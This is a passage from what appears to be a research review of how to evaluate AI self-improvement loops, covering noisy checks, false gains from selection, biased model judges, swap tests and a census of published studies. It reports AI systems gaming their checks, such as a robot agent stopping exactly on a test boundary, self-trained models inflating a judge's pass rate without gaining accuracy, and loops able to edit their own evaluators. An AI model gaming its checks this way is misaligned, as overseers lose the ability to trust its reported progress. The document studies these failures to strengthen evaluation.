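Lu then compares two ways of searching. Blind search submits the candidate programs in a fixed order until the checker accepts one. Guided search uses the same order, but after each failure the checker returns an input on which the program was wrong, together with the correct output. Guided search stores these counterexamples and skips any candidate that gets one of them wrong. It can't skip a correct program, because a correct program gets every counterexample right.

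The experiment ran both policies on every reachable task in 16 different orders, for a total of 36,864 paired runs:

| Inputs | Gates the agent may edit | Reachable tasks | Mean checks, blind | Mean checks, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lower gates | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | All gates | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Lower gates | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | All gates | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

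With eight inputs and all gates editable, feedback cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to 10.42, about a hundredfold. Both policies still solved all 2,187 tasks when they ran to the end. Computation fell less than the number of checks did, because the guided policy still has to test each skipped candidate against its stored counterexamples.

The wider permissions changed coverage, as Lu proves with one task. The desired program outputs one if either half of its inputs is all ones. When the first half is all ones and the second half is all zeros, the correct output is therefore one. AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into a zero, so the second half sends a zero to the root whichever gates the agent chooses there. Under the old permissions the root is always AND, which outputs zero if either side is zero, so no permitted edit can give the correct output. The repair is easy if the agent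 is allowed to change the root to OR.

Coverage and scores can even move in opposite directions. Suppose blind search is limited to 81 checks. Under the old permissions, it solves all 81 old tasks. With all seven gates editable, the solution to an old task could be any of 2,187 candidates, so a search in random order has only a 3.7% chance of finding it within 81 checks. The system with the wider frontier would therefore score much worse on those tasks.

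Both policies in the experiment are explicit search procedures, and no neural model was involved. The programs follow a tiny fixed grammar, and the checker has a complete and exact specification. That specification doubles in size with every added input and would have more than four billion rows at 32 inputs. The results therefore demonstrate the distinction, but they cannot be used to estimate how often real updates improve search and how often they widen reach.

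The distinction is harder to apply to coding agents. An agent that may write any patch of reasonable length starts with a very wide frontier, the same one a random text generator would have under the same rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent could already run shell commands, so its later tool for replacing selected lines probably made good edits easier to find without making new ones possible. For such agents, most valuable progress is likely to be better search, which has to be measured by success rates and costs. Lu's framework is more informative when an update changes tools, permissions or the checker.

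### Repeated checks and shared errors

Many checkers are partly random, and the obvious remedy is to run them several times. Lu shows when this works. Suppose that for every possible submission, the checker's probability of acceptance is either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. The checker then runs an odd number of times N on the same submission, with independent randomness each time, and accepts if most runs do. The probability that the majority gives the wrong verdict is at most

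e^(−N/18)

so 83 runs are enough to bring it below 1%.

Repeating the check makes the verdicts more reliable but doesn't widen what the checker accepts. A submission that passes a single run with probability 3/4 passes a majority of three runs with probability 27/32, or 84%. One that passes a single run with probability 1/4 passes the majority only 16% of the time. Taking the majority moves each probability further from 1/2 but never across it, so native reach and the frontier remain the same.

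The majority rule matters because if one acceptance out of three were enough, a bad submission with a 1/4 chance of passing each run would get through 58% of the time. The theorem also requires every run to examine the same submission. Generating a new answer each time and keeping any that passes is a search method, and it gives wrong answers more chances to be accepted.

Correlated model judges don't meet the theorem's conditions. If three judges always make the same mistakes, because they are copies of one model or because each sees the previous verdict, their majority is wrong exactly as often as a single judge. Independent random sampling from one model doesn't solve the problem if the model has a systematic bias. If the model accepts a fluent but wrong proof 90% of the time, a majority of three independent runs will accept it 97% of the time. A judge with excellent average accuracy may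 still fail the theorem's conditions on such answers, and repeated agreement can't show which answers those are.

Choosing a successor requires a further guarantee, because a loop makes many choices and any of them could accept a bad change. If the risk of accepting a bad change at choice i is at most δᵢ, whatever happened before, the risk of accepting at least one in the whole run is at most the sum of the δᵢ. For example, suppose a bad candidate has at most a 1/3 chance of passing a single check. Requiring each candidate to pass a majority of 137 independent checks then keeps the total risk over 100 choices below 5%.

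This calculation covers only randomness in the checks. The measured gain may also differ from the gain in actual use. Lu's method subtracts an allowance for that difference, but the allowance must be justified separately. Fresh randomness in the checker also does not help when a loop keeps choosing among candidates on the same benchmark tasks, because those choices gradually fit the system to the tasks.

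## Why can a loop's scores rise when the system has not improved?

An improvement loop keeps whichever version scores higher, so if the scores contain errors, it tends to keep versions whose errors raise their scores. These errors can be random, such as luck on a particular set of tasks, or systematic, such as a judge's bias toward confident answers. Both kinds can raise the development score when the system has not improved, but they need different safeguards.

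### Choosing the luckiest score

Every score from a finite test depends partly on luck. If an agent can fix 40% of all bugs of some kind, its score on a random sample of 100 has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues calculate how much a loop's scores can rise through luck alone. Their loop scores the original system and then N proposals, one after another, and accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version. They assume that every proposal is exactly as good as the original, so all differences in score are noise.

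The current version is always the one with the highest score so far. The loop therefore accepts the i-th proposal only if it has the highest of i + 1 scores, counting the original's. Each of those scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(i + 1). The first proposal has a one in two chance, and the ninety-ninth has one in a hundred. The expected number of accepted proposals is

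1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

which is about 4.2 for 99 proposals.

The final version's score is the highest of all N + 1 scores. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while the original's expected score is the mean itself. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, 99 useless proposals therefore produce an average reported gain of about 12.5 points.

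| Useless proposals | Accepted on average | Average false gain, with noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 16.2 |

By this standard, the bug-repairing agent's rise from 40 to 55 over thirty rounds is weak evidence of improvement. Even if all thirty proposed edits were useless, about three would be accepted and the score would rise by about 10 points.

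The false gain also rises quickly and then flattens, much as a real gain would if the search were running out of easy improvements. It averages 2.8 points after one proposal, 7.7 after nine and 12.5 after 99.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every version. In practice they are usually correlated, because all the versions work on the same tasks and an easy set raises every score. Correlation reduces the false gain. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the average gain after 99 proposals falls by half, to about 6 points, although the loop still accepts 4.2 proposals on average. If the errors are perfectly correlated, no useless proposal scores higher, so the loop accepts none. Real proposals also build on earlier ones, and some loops require a minimum margin before they accept a change. Chen and colleagues therefore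 treat their result as a reference point, not a limit on what real loops can do.

They also cite Athanor, a system that automates research on the later stages of model training, as a case that fits this pattern. Its developers retested 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first result was higher than the average of the later ones. If the candidates had not been selected for their high first results, one would expect this for about half.

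### Safeguards against luck

The most direct safeguard is an audit on held-out tasks. Luck on the development tasks doesn't carry over to the held-out ones, so if no proposal is really better, the expected audited gain is zero. But if developers test ten checkpoints on the held-out tasks and report only the best score, they are again selecting for luck.

Developers can also measure the false gain with a null control. They run the same loop with the same number of proposals, but shuffle the feedback or use proposals that can't help. If the real loop gains 15 points and the control gains 10, luck could explain most of the result. Because the control uses the real tasks, developers don't have to assume how the errors are correlated, but running it roughly doubles the cost of the experiment.

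A third option is a stricter rule for accepting changes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents one called REUSE, which limits the chance of accepting even one false improvement in the whole run. It lets the loop use the same test tasks in every round.

Standard corrections for multiple comparisons assume that nobody used the test data to choose the candidates. A loop violates this assumption because its later proposals respond to earlier results and may come to fit the test tasks. REUSE limits what the improver can learn from those tasks by showing it which proposal the loop accepted, if any, but no scores. The improver can still study separate development data freely. The test tasks can then influence later proposals only through the sequence of past decisions. Once that sequence is fixed, the next proposals do not depend on the test tasks,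 so an ordinary statistical test is valid. REUSE divides its permitted error among all the sequences that could have occurred.

Suppose each round has K proposals, and the loop has accepted p changes in the first t − 1 rounds. Let C(t − 1, p) be the number of ways to choose the p rounds in which it accepted one. There are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible sequences. If α is the permitted chance of any false acceptance in the run, each comparison in round t gets an error allowance of

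α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

Over all rounds and sequences, these allowances add up to no more than α.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the test counts only those on which the proposal and the current version get different results. A proposal that is no better wins each of these with a probability of at most one half. Suppose α is 5% and K is 8. In the first round, ten wins and no losses are enough for acceptance. In round 100, after three accepted changes, the proposal needs 52 wins and no losses. REUSE requires slightly more, because it reserves part of the allowance for estimating the size of the gain. The allowance has shrunk by a factor of about four trillion, but the number of wins required has grown only fivefold, because each further win halves the probability of getting such a result by luck.

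Sun and colleagues tried the rule in a live loop. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies land by its forest cover. They ran the loop 30 times with each of eight acceptance rules, then checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples that none of the rules had used. With 2,000 test examples, four of the rules gave these results:

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Real improvement, in points |
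|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Search over a population of the best versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Permitted error divided equally (Bonferroni) | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The share of accepted changes that were false reached 20.7% with the population search and was zero with REUSE. But taking the highest score produced an equally good classifier, even though about one in five of its accepted changes was false. Its test score overstated the total improvement by only 0.43 points. In this experiment, false acceptances made it harder to tell which changes had helped but did little harm to the final classifier.

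The Bonferroni rule also avoided false acceptances, although it doesn't correct for proposals that adapt to earlier results, so the experiment doesn't show that REUSE's correction for this was necessary. REUSE did better with 2,000 examples, probably because its error allowance is larger in the first few rounds, when large gains are still available. With 10,000 examples the difference was small (7.19 points against 6.90).

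Most agent benchmarks are far smaller. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine's experiments, the starting agent solved 24 of 60 tasks, so a later version could solve at most 36 more. Under the conditions in the example, REUSE could not accept any change to that agent in round 100. With so few tasks, researchers have to stop the loop early, collect more tasks or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Errors that the audit shares

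REUSE guarantees only that the score improves, so it does not protect against a grader that is systematically wrong. Held-out tasks don't help either if the audit's grader makes the same mistakes as the development judge.

Chen and colleagues express this with a simple formula. Let b be the amount by which the development judge overrates a system, apart from random noise. Let λ (lambda) be the extent to which the audit's grader shares that bias, from 0 if its errors are unrelated to 1 if it is the same judge used in the same way. If the audit's remaining errors average out to zero, then

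expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × expected value of (b for the final system − b for the initial system)

Suppose a judge overrates the original agent by 2 points and the final one by 12, because the loop has selected for answers that sound confident. An audit by a different judge that shares 80% of this bias (λ = 0.8) would overstate the gain by 8 points.

A constant bias in the judge cancels out when scores are compared. But selection tends to make the bias grow, because among equally good proposals the loop keeps the ones its judge overrates most. Using another company's model as the auditor may not reduce this error much, because models from different developers can share a bias. To estimate λ, developers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as running the code or asking a panel of experts.

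Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this kind of error in self-play. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Over three runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy against an answer key withheld from training stayed at about 0.20.

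Zhou kept the same training method but used the answer key as the reward instead of the judge. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the judge's scores were not inflated. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's scores as the reward.

The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy a is

(1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of right answers rejected)

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. In this experiment the limit was about 0.80 and the gap reached 0.74. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without written reasoning. In a test that allowed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy started at 84% and the gap was only 0.09. The result is most relevant to loops that work on problems their model usually gets wrong.

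Judges built on other models made many of the same mistakes. In one run, the share of wrong answers accepted by a Llama judge rose from 48% to 57%, and by a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%. Even when Zhou required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, compared with 44% before. Much of the weakness therefore existed before training.

A change in procedure worked much better than adding judges. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. This worked because the judge could solve most of the problems itself and numerical answers are easy to compare, unlike essays or research plans.

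*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a similar split between acceptance and accuracy. In one case, training against a model judge raised the judge's acceptance of held-out answers from 0.57 to 0.91. Accuracy showed no detectable gain when the model chose the most likely token at each step. When the model sampled its answers at random, accuracy rose by 13 and 23 points in the two cases tested, because the samples moved closer to the answers the model already favored. Whether an audit finds an improvement here depends on how the auditors generate the answers, so they should generate them the way users will.

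### Gains that transfer weakly

Some loops produce real gains that are narrower than their scores suggest. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop that ran for 123 rounds on a simulated kitchen robot. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. Coding agents wrote the robot's skills and installed outside models for perception and planning. Each change had to fix a recorded failure, then pass trials on fresh scenes and on a task the agents never saw. The loop kept accepting changes, but the robot never completed the target task.

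Part of the problem was the grading. The test used a spherical boundary to check whether the robot had reached an object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary. People had to repair the testing code about twice for every change the loop accepted.

Other changes were improvements that didn't affect the result. The robot's chance of completing the task is the product of its chances of completing each step once it has completed the earlier ones. If it has no chance of finding the top shelf, better grasping can't help. In round 118, a new grasping skill beat the old one on unseen scenes, including the held-out task. But the robot still couldn't find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes, and it still failed to grasp in the fourth.

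The loop did develop one useful skill largely by itself. After people corrected the evaluator so that it reported when the target was out of view, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in the planner that came with it, and built a working search routine. The study covers one long run without a control, so it can't show how another design would have performed.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, compared five methods for improving harnesses. Each started from the same harness, used Claude Opus 4.8 with fixed weights, and could test the same number of candidates. The development tasks came from a benchmark of legal work. Xia and colleagues then ran each final harness on other tasks from that benchmark and on three other benchmarks of professional work:

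| Harness | Development tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The four older methods all gained between 1.6 and 2.3 points on the held-out legal tasks, so they did more than memorize the development tasks. But on the other benchmarks, none gained more than a point and two scored lower than before. An audit on new legal tasks alone would have supported a claim about legal work, but not one about professional work in general.

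RRSI, the researchers' own method, had the smallest development gain and the largest gain on the other benchmarks. It limits how many edits a proposal may combine, and before the loop scores any edits, a separate critic rejects those that refer to particular tasks. It also requires any large increase in token use to bring a matching gain. Without these restrictions, the development score rose to 92.8 but the average on the other benchmarks fell to 40.3.

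Model judges graded the legal tasks and at least two of the other benchmarks, so a shared preference could have inflated the gains. Xia and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on engineering design, where simulators grade the results. RRSI gained 4.9 points on the development benchmark and 4.3 on a different one. On the legal development tasks, RRSI's harness used about 55% more tokens than the starting harness, so their budgets weren't matched. The extra tokens are unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the four older methods used even more and did worse.

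*ModularRSI* (2026) also found modest gains when the development tasks came from outside the final benchmark. Two of the older methods, AHE and Meta-Harness, raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 47.57% to 49.81% and 49.44%, respectively.

The Mendel Gödel Machine produced a larger gain, and part of it carried over to other benchmarks. The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine by giving the improver records to compare, either of one agent on several tasks or of two agents on the same task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to edit a coding agent that ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The agent's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided the search. They then stopped all editing and tested the agent on 60 tasks from each of two other benchmarks. Its accuracy rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench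 Multilingual.

How much of the gain was lost depends on whether it is measured in relative terms or in percentage points. The final agent solved 83% more Polyglot development tasks than the original agent, 60% more SWE-bench Pro tasks and 32% more Multilingual tasks. In percentage points, the gain on SWE-bench Pro was less than a quarter of the gain on Polyglot, but SWE-bench Pro is also much harder.

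The agent solved 210 of the 225 tasks (93.3%) in the full Polyglot benchmark, so it hadn't simply memorized its 60 development tasks, either. The edits seem to have improved its performance on this type of exercise in general, and some also helped with larger software projects. By contrast, the agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced from the same starting point lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, though that is only two tasks out of 60 and could be due to chance.

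These examples can't show how often a loop's gains are false, because most studies don't report both the development and audit scores needed to reveal a disagreement. Chen and colleagues found 24 studies whose development gains carried over only partly or not at all, but in six of them the problem affected a baseline, a partial version of the method or a rejected candidate. Chen and colleagues do not conclude that current loops fail to improve systems.

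## How can one tell whether the improver itself has become better?

Both the improver and the system it improves change over a loop's rounds, so a larger audited gain in a late round than in an early one can come from either change. Comparing the gains therefore doesn't by itself show whether the improver has become better.

Suppose the bug-repairing agent's loop also rewrites the improver's instructions, and the audited gain is 1 point in round five and 3 points in round twenty-five. The later instructions may be better, or the agent may have entered round twenty-five with an obvious fault, such as a new tool that fails on long files, which the improver would have caught just as easily with its original instructions.

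### What the history of a run leaves open

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no number of ordinary runs can settle the question. Let g(s, I) be the expected audited gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget, where s covers everything the loop retains apart from the improver. A later improver I′ is better than I at s if

g(s, I′) > g(s, I)

Each round of a run pairs the current system with the current improver. If the system's state fully determines which improver comes with it, the run never tries two improvers on the same system. The records then can't show whether the improver makes a difference, because exactly the same records could occur if the results depended only on the system. Further runs don't help, because they contain the same pairings.

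Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. The earlier improver works on A and the later one on B:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | gain of 0.1 | never tried |
| Later improver | never tried | gain of 0.8 |

In their example, any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B, so the two improvers are equally good and the 0.7 difference comes entirely from the systems. But the same two observations would also occur if the earlier improver gained 0.1 from either system and the later one gained 0.8 from either.

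Comparing only rounds that start from equal scores doesn't reliably show which improver is better, because agents with the same score can differ in how easy they are to improve. An agent that fails only because of its answer format, as the starting agent in *Hyperagents* did in paper review, could score much higher after a small correction. An agent that scores zero because it can't solve any of its problems would be much harder to improve.

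The proof assumes a strict link between system and improver. Random edits can break that link by pairing the same system with different improvers, and the records then contain some useful comparisons. Researchers could also assume a rule for how gains depend on the system, but the conclusion would be only as reliable as that rule. Loops that change their improver only through their own retained edits come close to having the strict link.

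### Swap tests and frozen improvers

A swap test fills in the missing pairings by experiment:

1. Save a starting system, an earlier improver and a later one.
2. Make two copies of the starting system. They must be identical in everything except the improver, including notes in memory and stored files.
3. Run the earlier improver on one copy and the later improver on the other, with the same budget.
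4. Audit the two resulting systems on held-out tasks.
5. Repeat the comparison, because both improvers' proposals depend partly on chance, and report the average difference with its uncertainty.

For the bug-repairing agent, the developers could test both improvers, the original instructions and the round-thirty instructions, on the original agent, which repairs 40% of bugs. If the original instructions raise that to 46% on average and the round-thirty instructions raise it to 51%, the later improver is 5 points better when starting from that agent. It may be no better when starting from the 55% agent, which has different faults. The developers therefore need to state whether they claim an advantage for one starting system or an average advantage across several.

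An agent that edits its own code may have no separate improver to move. Developers can still run the test by having the later agent edit a copy of the earlier agent.

In a frozen-improver control, researchers run the whole loop twice from the same start, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver making every edit. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a full run. It doesn't compare two improvers on the same system, because the two runs soon produce different systems.

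The changing improver could outperform the frozen one because one early edit to it helped in round three, even if the final improver is no better than the original. It could also do worse despite ending with a better improver, if it used much of its budget to change itself. The frozen-improver control is therefore more useful for deciding whether to make an improver editable, but showing that the later improver is better requires the swap test.

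### What swap tests have found

STOP's 2023 experiments included a swap test. Zelikman and colleagues gave the seed improver and its successors the same task and the same simple starting program, then scored the resulting programs on 50 new instances of the task. The later improvers did better with GPT-4 and worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

With all three models, each rewritten improver carried out the next rewrite, so every loop passed on its changes. Only GPT-4's changes made the improver better. A system can therefore use a new improver to make all later changes and get worse as a result, as happened with the weaker models.

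In the comparison on unfamiliar tasks, one of GPT-4's improvers also beat the seed on max-cut, a problem about dividing a network into two parts, by 74.2% to 58.7%. Zelikman and colleagues chose one of the better improvers for this comparison, so a typical run may give a smaller margin.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Their system can write training data, edit its harness and train its weights, and a scheduler decides which to do next. A complete round of improvement with a fixed budget is called a "term", and after each one a meta agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays every role.

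Tan and colleagues ran one term and made two copies of the resulting system. The original improver worked on one copy and the rewritten improver on the other, with the same budget and the same sealed test tasks. The original improver added an average of 4.9 points over five runs and four benchmarks, and the rewritten one added 7.2. The rewritten improver did better on every benchmark, by 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at the low end and 3.3 points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, at the high end.

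This is the clearest evidence so far that a current system has improved its own improver, but the effect is small. On 60 AIME problems, 3.3 points is about two problems. The equal budgets also exclude the resources used to rewrite the improver, which Tan and colleagues account for separately.

The advantage may also be specific to this system. Before rewriting the instructions, the meta agent had read the full record of the first term, so it may have learned what works for this model and these kinds of tasks. That would still make it a better improver for the system it has to improve next. To find out whether it had learned something more general, researchers would need to repeat the test starting from an unrelated system.

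AIDE²'s swap test, which compared two agents at running the improvement loop, had no clear winner. Srikanth and colleagues call it an "ignition test" because they expect gains to accelerate only if the agents a loop discovers run it better than the agent that discovered them. Both arms started from the research agent that the loop had accepted at step 47. That agent also proposed the rewrites in one arm, while Weco's human-built agent proposed them in the other, as it had in the main run.

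Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The discovered agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built agent's at 0.782. The discovered agent's average reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent's after about 40, but the runs varied too much to establish a difference with only three per arm. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say only that the discovered agent showed no obvious loss of ability in its new role.

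Even a clear difference in these grades would have needed an audit, because both arms used the grade to select their rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues thought it would be too expensive to do more runs and test every final agent externally. The tasks may also have left little room for a difference to appear, since the main run had ended at 0.778 despite a much weaker start.

Chen and colleagues list two further swap tests with matched budgets, and the later improver did better in both. One, in a system called Sivia, compares the initial and learned versions of a component that updates an agent's skills. The other, in MASS, compares two generations of a model as optimizers of the same workflows. However, MASS uses one model as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Scores from model judges rose, but results on two benchmarks that use executable tests were flat.

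### What frozen-improver controls have found

The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* both include runs in which the starting improver makes all the edits:

| System and task | Improver can change | Improver frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| Hyperagents, paper review | 71.0% | 0.0% |
| Hyperagents, reward design | 0.372 | 0.213 |

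Letting the improver change helped in all four comparisons. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench runs differed in cost, which may explain some of the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents fixed even when the improver could change.

The results in *Hyperagents* are medians over five runs of each method, and both differences are statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains came partly from a better meta agent. But the paper-review gap may overstate the effect, because a score of zero after 100 rounds suggests that the frozen meta agent never corrected the answer format.

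### Why the Hyperagents transfer test is not quite a swap test

Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved meta agents in a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They took the hyperagents whose descendants had improved the most in the runs on paper review and reward design. They then kept each meta agent fixed while it produced new task agents for 50 rounds. They measured the rise in test score from the starting task agent to the best new one, which they selected using separate validation tasks.

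The original meta agent had a median gain of zero over five runs. Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine also gained almost nothing, while the evolved hyperagents gained a great deal. None of these agents had practiced on mathematics grading, so the hyperagents seem to have learned something useful beyond their original tasks.

But Zhang and colleagues moved each whole hyperagent, including its task agent, so the evolved and original meta agents had different starting systems. An evolved task agent might already have contained well-organized decision-making code, which any meta agent could have adapted to the new domain. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as the one between systems A and B, and Chen and colleagues do not count it as a swap test.

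A November 2026 version of the paper, released after Chen and colleagues' cutoff, reports an ablation that addresses this objection. In the ablation, nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent. This result considerably strengthens the original comparison's case for a better improver.

### What would show compounding

Improvements compound only if, in swap tests, each new improver beats the previous one by a larger margin than before. Suppose four successive improvers raise the same starting system's score by 4, 5, 7 and 11 points. The margins are 1, 2 and 4 points, so the improvements compound over this stretch. If the gains are 4, 7, 9 and 10 points instead, each improver is still better than the last, but the margins shrink from 3 points to 1, so the improvements do not compound.

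Such a test needs a record of the resources each improver used and a starting system with enough room for improvement that the best improvers don't all reach the same ceiling. Chen and colleagues suggest that a study could measure growth in gain per unit of resources used, as long as it states the measure and the number of generations it covers.

MetaRSI's longer runs show why a rising total gain isn't enough to tell whether the improver has become better. Over five terms, the system gained 26.2 points with updates from the meta agent and 20.7 without them. The gap widened every term, from 2.3 points after the second to 5.5 after the fifth, which Tan and colleagues describe as compounding. But the gain per term fell both with the updates, from 7.2 points in term two to 1.4 in term five, and without them, from 4.9 to 0.7. The difference in gain per term therefore shrank from 2.3 points to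 0.7.

These figures don't show that the improver stopped getting better, either. The two improvers started from the same system only in the second term. After that, the improver on the path with the updates was working on a stronger system, which may have been harder to improve.

Tan and colleagues also report compounding in six leading models that edited their own harnesses, with average gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points over three terms. This report classes that as accumulation, because the gains add up but do not grow. The models' average score was 91.3% by the end, which left little room for large gains.

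Two studies listed by Chen and colleagues came closer to the right design by testing several generations of improvers from a common start. RSIFlow compared meta agents from rounds zero to four on the same initial task agent, and a 2025 experiment by Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada made a similar comparison over three iterations. The later improvers did better in both, but neither study states that the budgets were equal.

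None of these experiments establishes compounding, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their own results do not show self-accelerating improvement. Part of the difficulty is statistical. The smallest possible test needs three improvers, with average gains g₀, g₁ and g₂, and has to estimate

(g₂ − g₁) − (g₁ − g₀) = g₂ − 2g₁ + g₀

If single runs vary equally for all three improvers, this estimate has three times the variance of a simple difference between two of them, given the same number of runs per improver. Matching the precision of a two-improver swap test would therefore take three times as many runs per improver, or four and a half times as many in total. For AIDE², that would mean 27 runs of 50 steps instead of six, and six were already too few to show which of two improvers was better.

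## How well does published research support its claims of self-improvement?

Chen and colleagues measured how often studies report the evidence their claims need, and found that few run a swap test. Earlier surveys had described what good evidence would look like but had not measured how often researchers provide it.

### What the census counted

The 173 preprints in the census come from a search of the preprint server arXiv on 17 October 2026. Chen and colleagues kept a study only if its researchers had built an improvement loop, run it and claimed an improvement, which excluded surveys, pure theory and most benchmarks. They did not exclude loops that failed. The main results concern the 90 of the remaining 114 studies that describe their own system as recursively self-improving. The other 24 mention the idea only as a motivation or a distant goal.

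For each study, Chen and colleagues recorded 30 items, such as what the study claims, how often the full loop ran, and whether the study also used its final test tasks to choose a checkpoint. A language-model assistant first read the full texts and proposed an answer for every item, with a supporting passage. A human then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers.

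The assistant and the human coder disagreed on 177 of the 900 items in the sample. A third reader, who did not know which answer came from the assistant, settled each disagreement from the full text and sided with the human coder in 174 cases. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the human-checked answers as the reference. They clarified the rules and recoded the remaining studies with the same assistance, but no human reviewed those answers one by one, except for comparisons between improvers, which an independent coder assessed wherever a study claimed a better improver or seemed to include such a comparison.

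Some items were much easier to code than others. The assistant and the human coder agreed for 97% of studies on whether the loop had audited reruns. They agreed for only 67% on whether the test tasks were used in selection, compared with about 48% expected by chance.

### The main rates

The table shows the 90 studies alongside the human-checked sample and a comparison set of 20 established works. The sample has 29 studies because one proved ineligible. Seven of those 29 use recursive self-improvement only as a motivation.

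| Evidence reported | 90 studies | Human-checked sample | 20 established works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some test of the product beyond the development tasks | 90% | 83% | 95% |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% | 45% |
| Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% | 30% |
| Audits of two or more reruns of the loop | 22% | 14% | 25% |
| A comparison with another method at a matched budget | 37% | 34% | 20% |
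| A null control, such as shuffled feedback | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| A swap test at a matched budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 | not reported | 1 of 8 |

For the 22 sampled studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving, the second and fourth rates are 45% and 14%. The 60% in the first column is probably too high, since most of it comes from the assistant's more generous coding.

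The first two rows differ by 27 studies. In 14 of these, the researchers also used the test tasks to make selections, such as the best checkpoint. In another five, only part of the main result came from held-out tasks, and the other eight did not report how the test tasks related to the loop. Readers of these papers can't tell how much of a benchmark gain would hold on new tasks.

Audited reruns are even rarer than tests on untouched tasks, and the human check supports this. Ten studies in the sample tested on untouched tasks without auditing reruns, while only two did the reverse. But audits across rounds were about as common as tests on untouched tasks, so the sample doesn't show that evidence about products is generally good and evidence about processes is generally poor.

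Of the 45 studies that claim accumulating gains, 27 ran audits across rounds or checkpoints. Only seven reported development and audit scores for the same rounds, which readers need in order to check whether the two diverged. Fourteen had neither audits across rounds nor audited reruns.

The way changes are graded is a separate problem. In 34 of the 90 studies, the self-improvement loop chose changes based at least partly on a model judge or the system's own judgment. In 14, the system could change its own evaluator, and eight of those reported no fixed outside reference to check the evaluator against.

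Chen and colleagues also compared each study's title, abstract and introduction with what its experiments tested. They found a gap in 30% of the 90 studies and in 55% of the 22 human-checked ones. HELIX, for example, has "model-harness co-evolution" in its title but did not train an updated model. These figures don't measure how often studies exaggerate, because they also count statements of motivation, and the two coders initially agreed on only 53% of studies.

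### Claims of a better improver

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 include some related comparison. Four have a swap test at a matched budget, and three have a swap test but don't state that the budgets were equal. Seven use a frozen-improver control. The other nine compare something else, such as a fixed evaluator with an adapting one, or the study's own method with a competitor's.

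Two experiments that both coders had accepted did not meet the strict definition of a swap test. One was the transfer test in *Hyperagents*. The other came from SwarmRSI, where the later system carried parts of earlier solutions into the new tasks. Even without the budget requirement, only seven of the 26 studies qualify.

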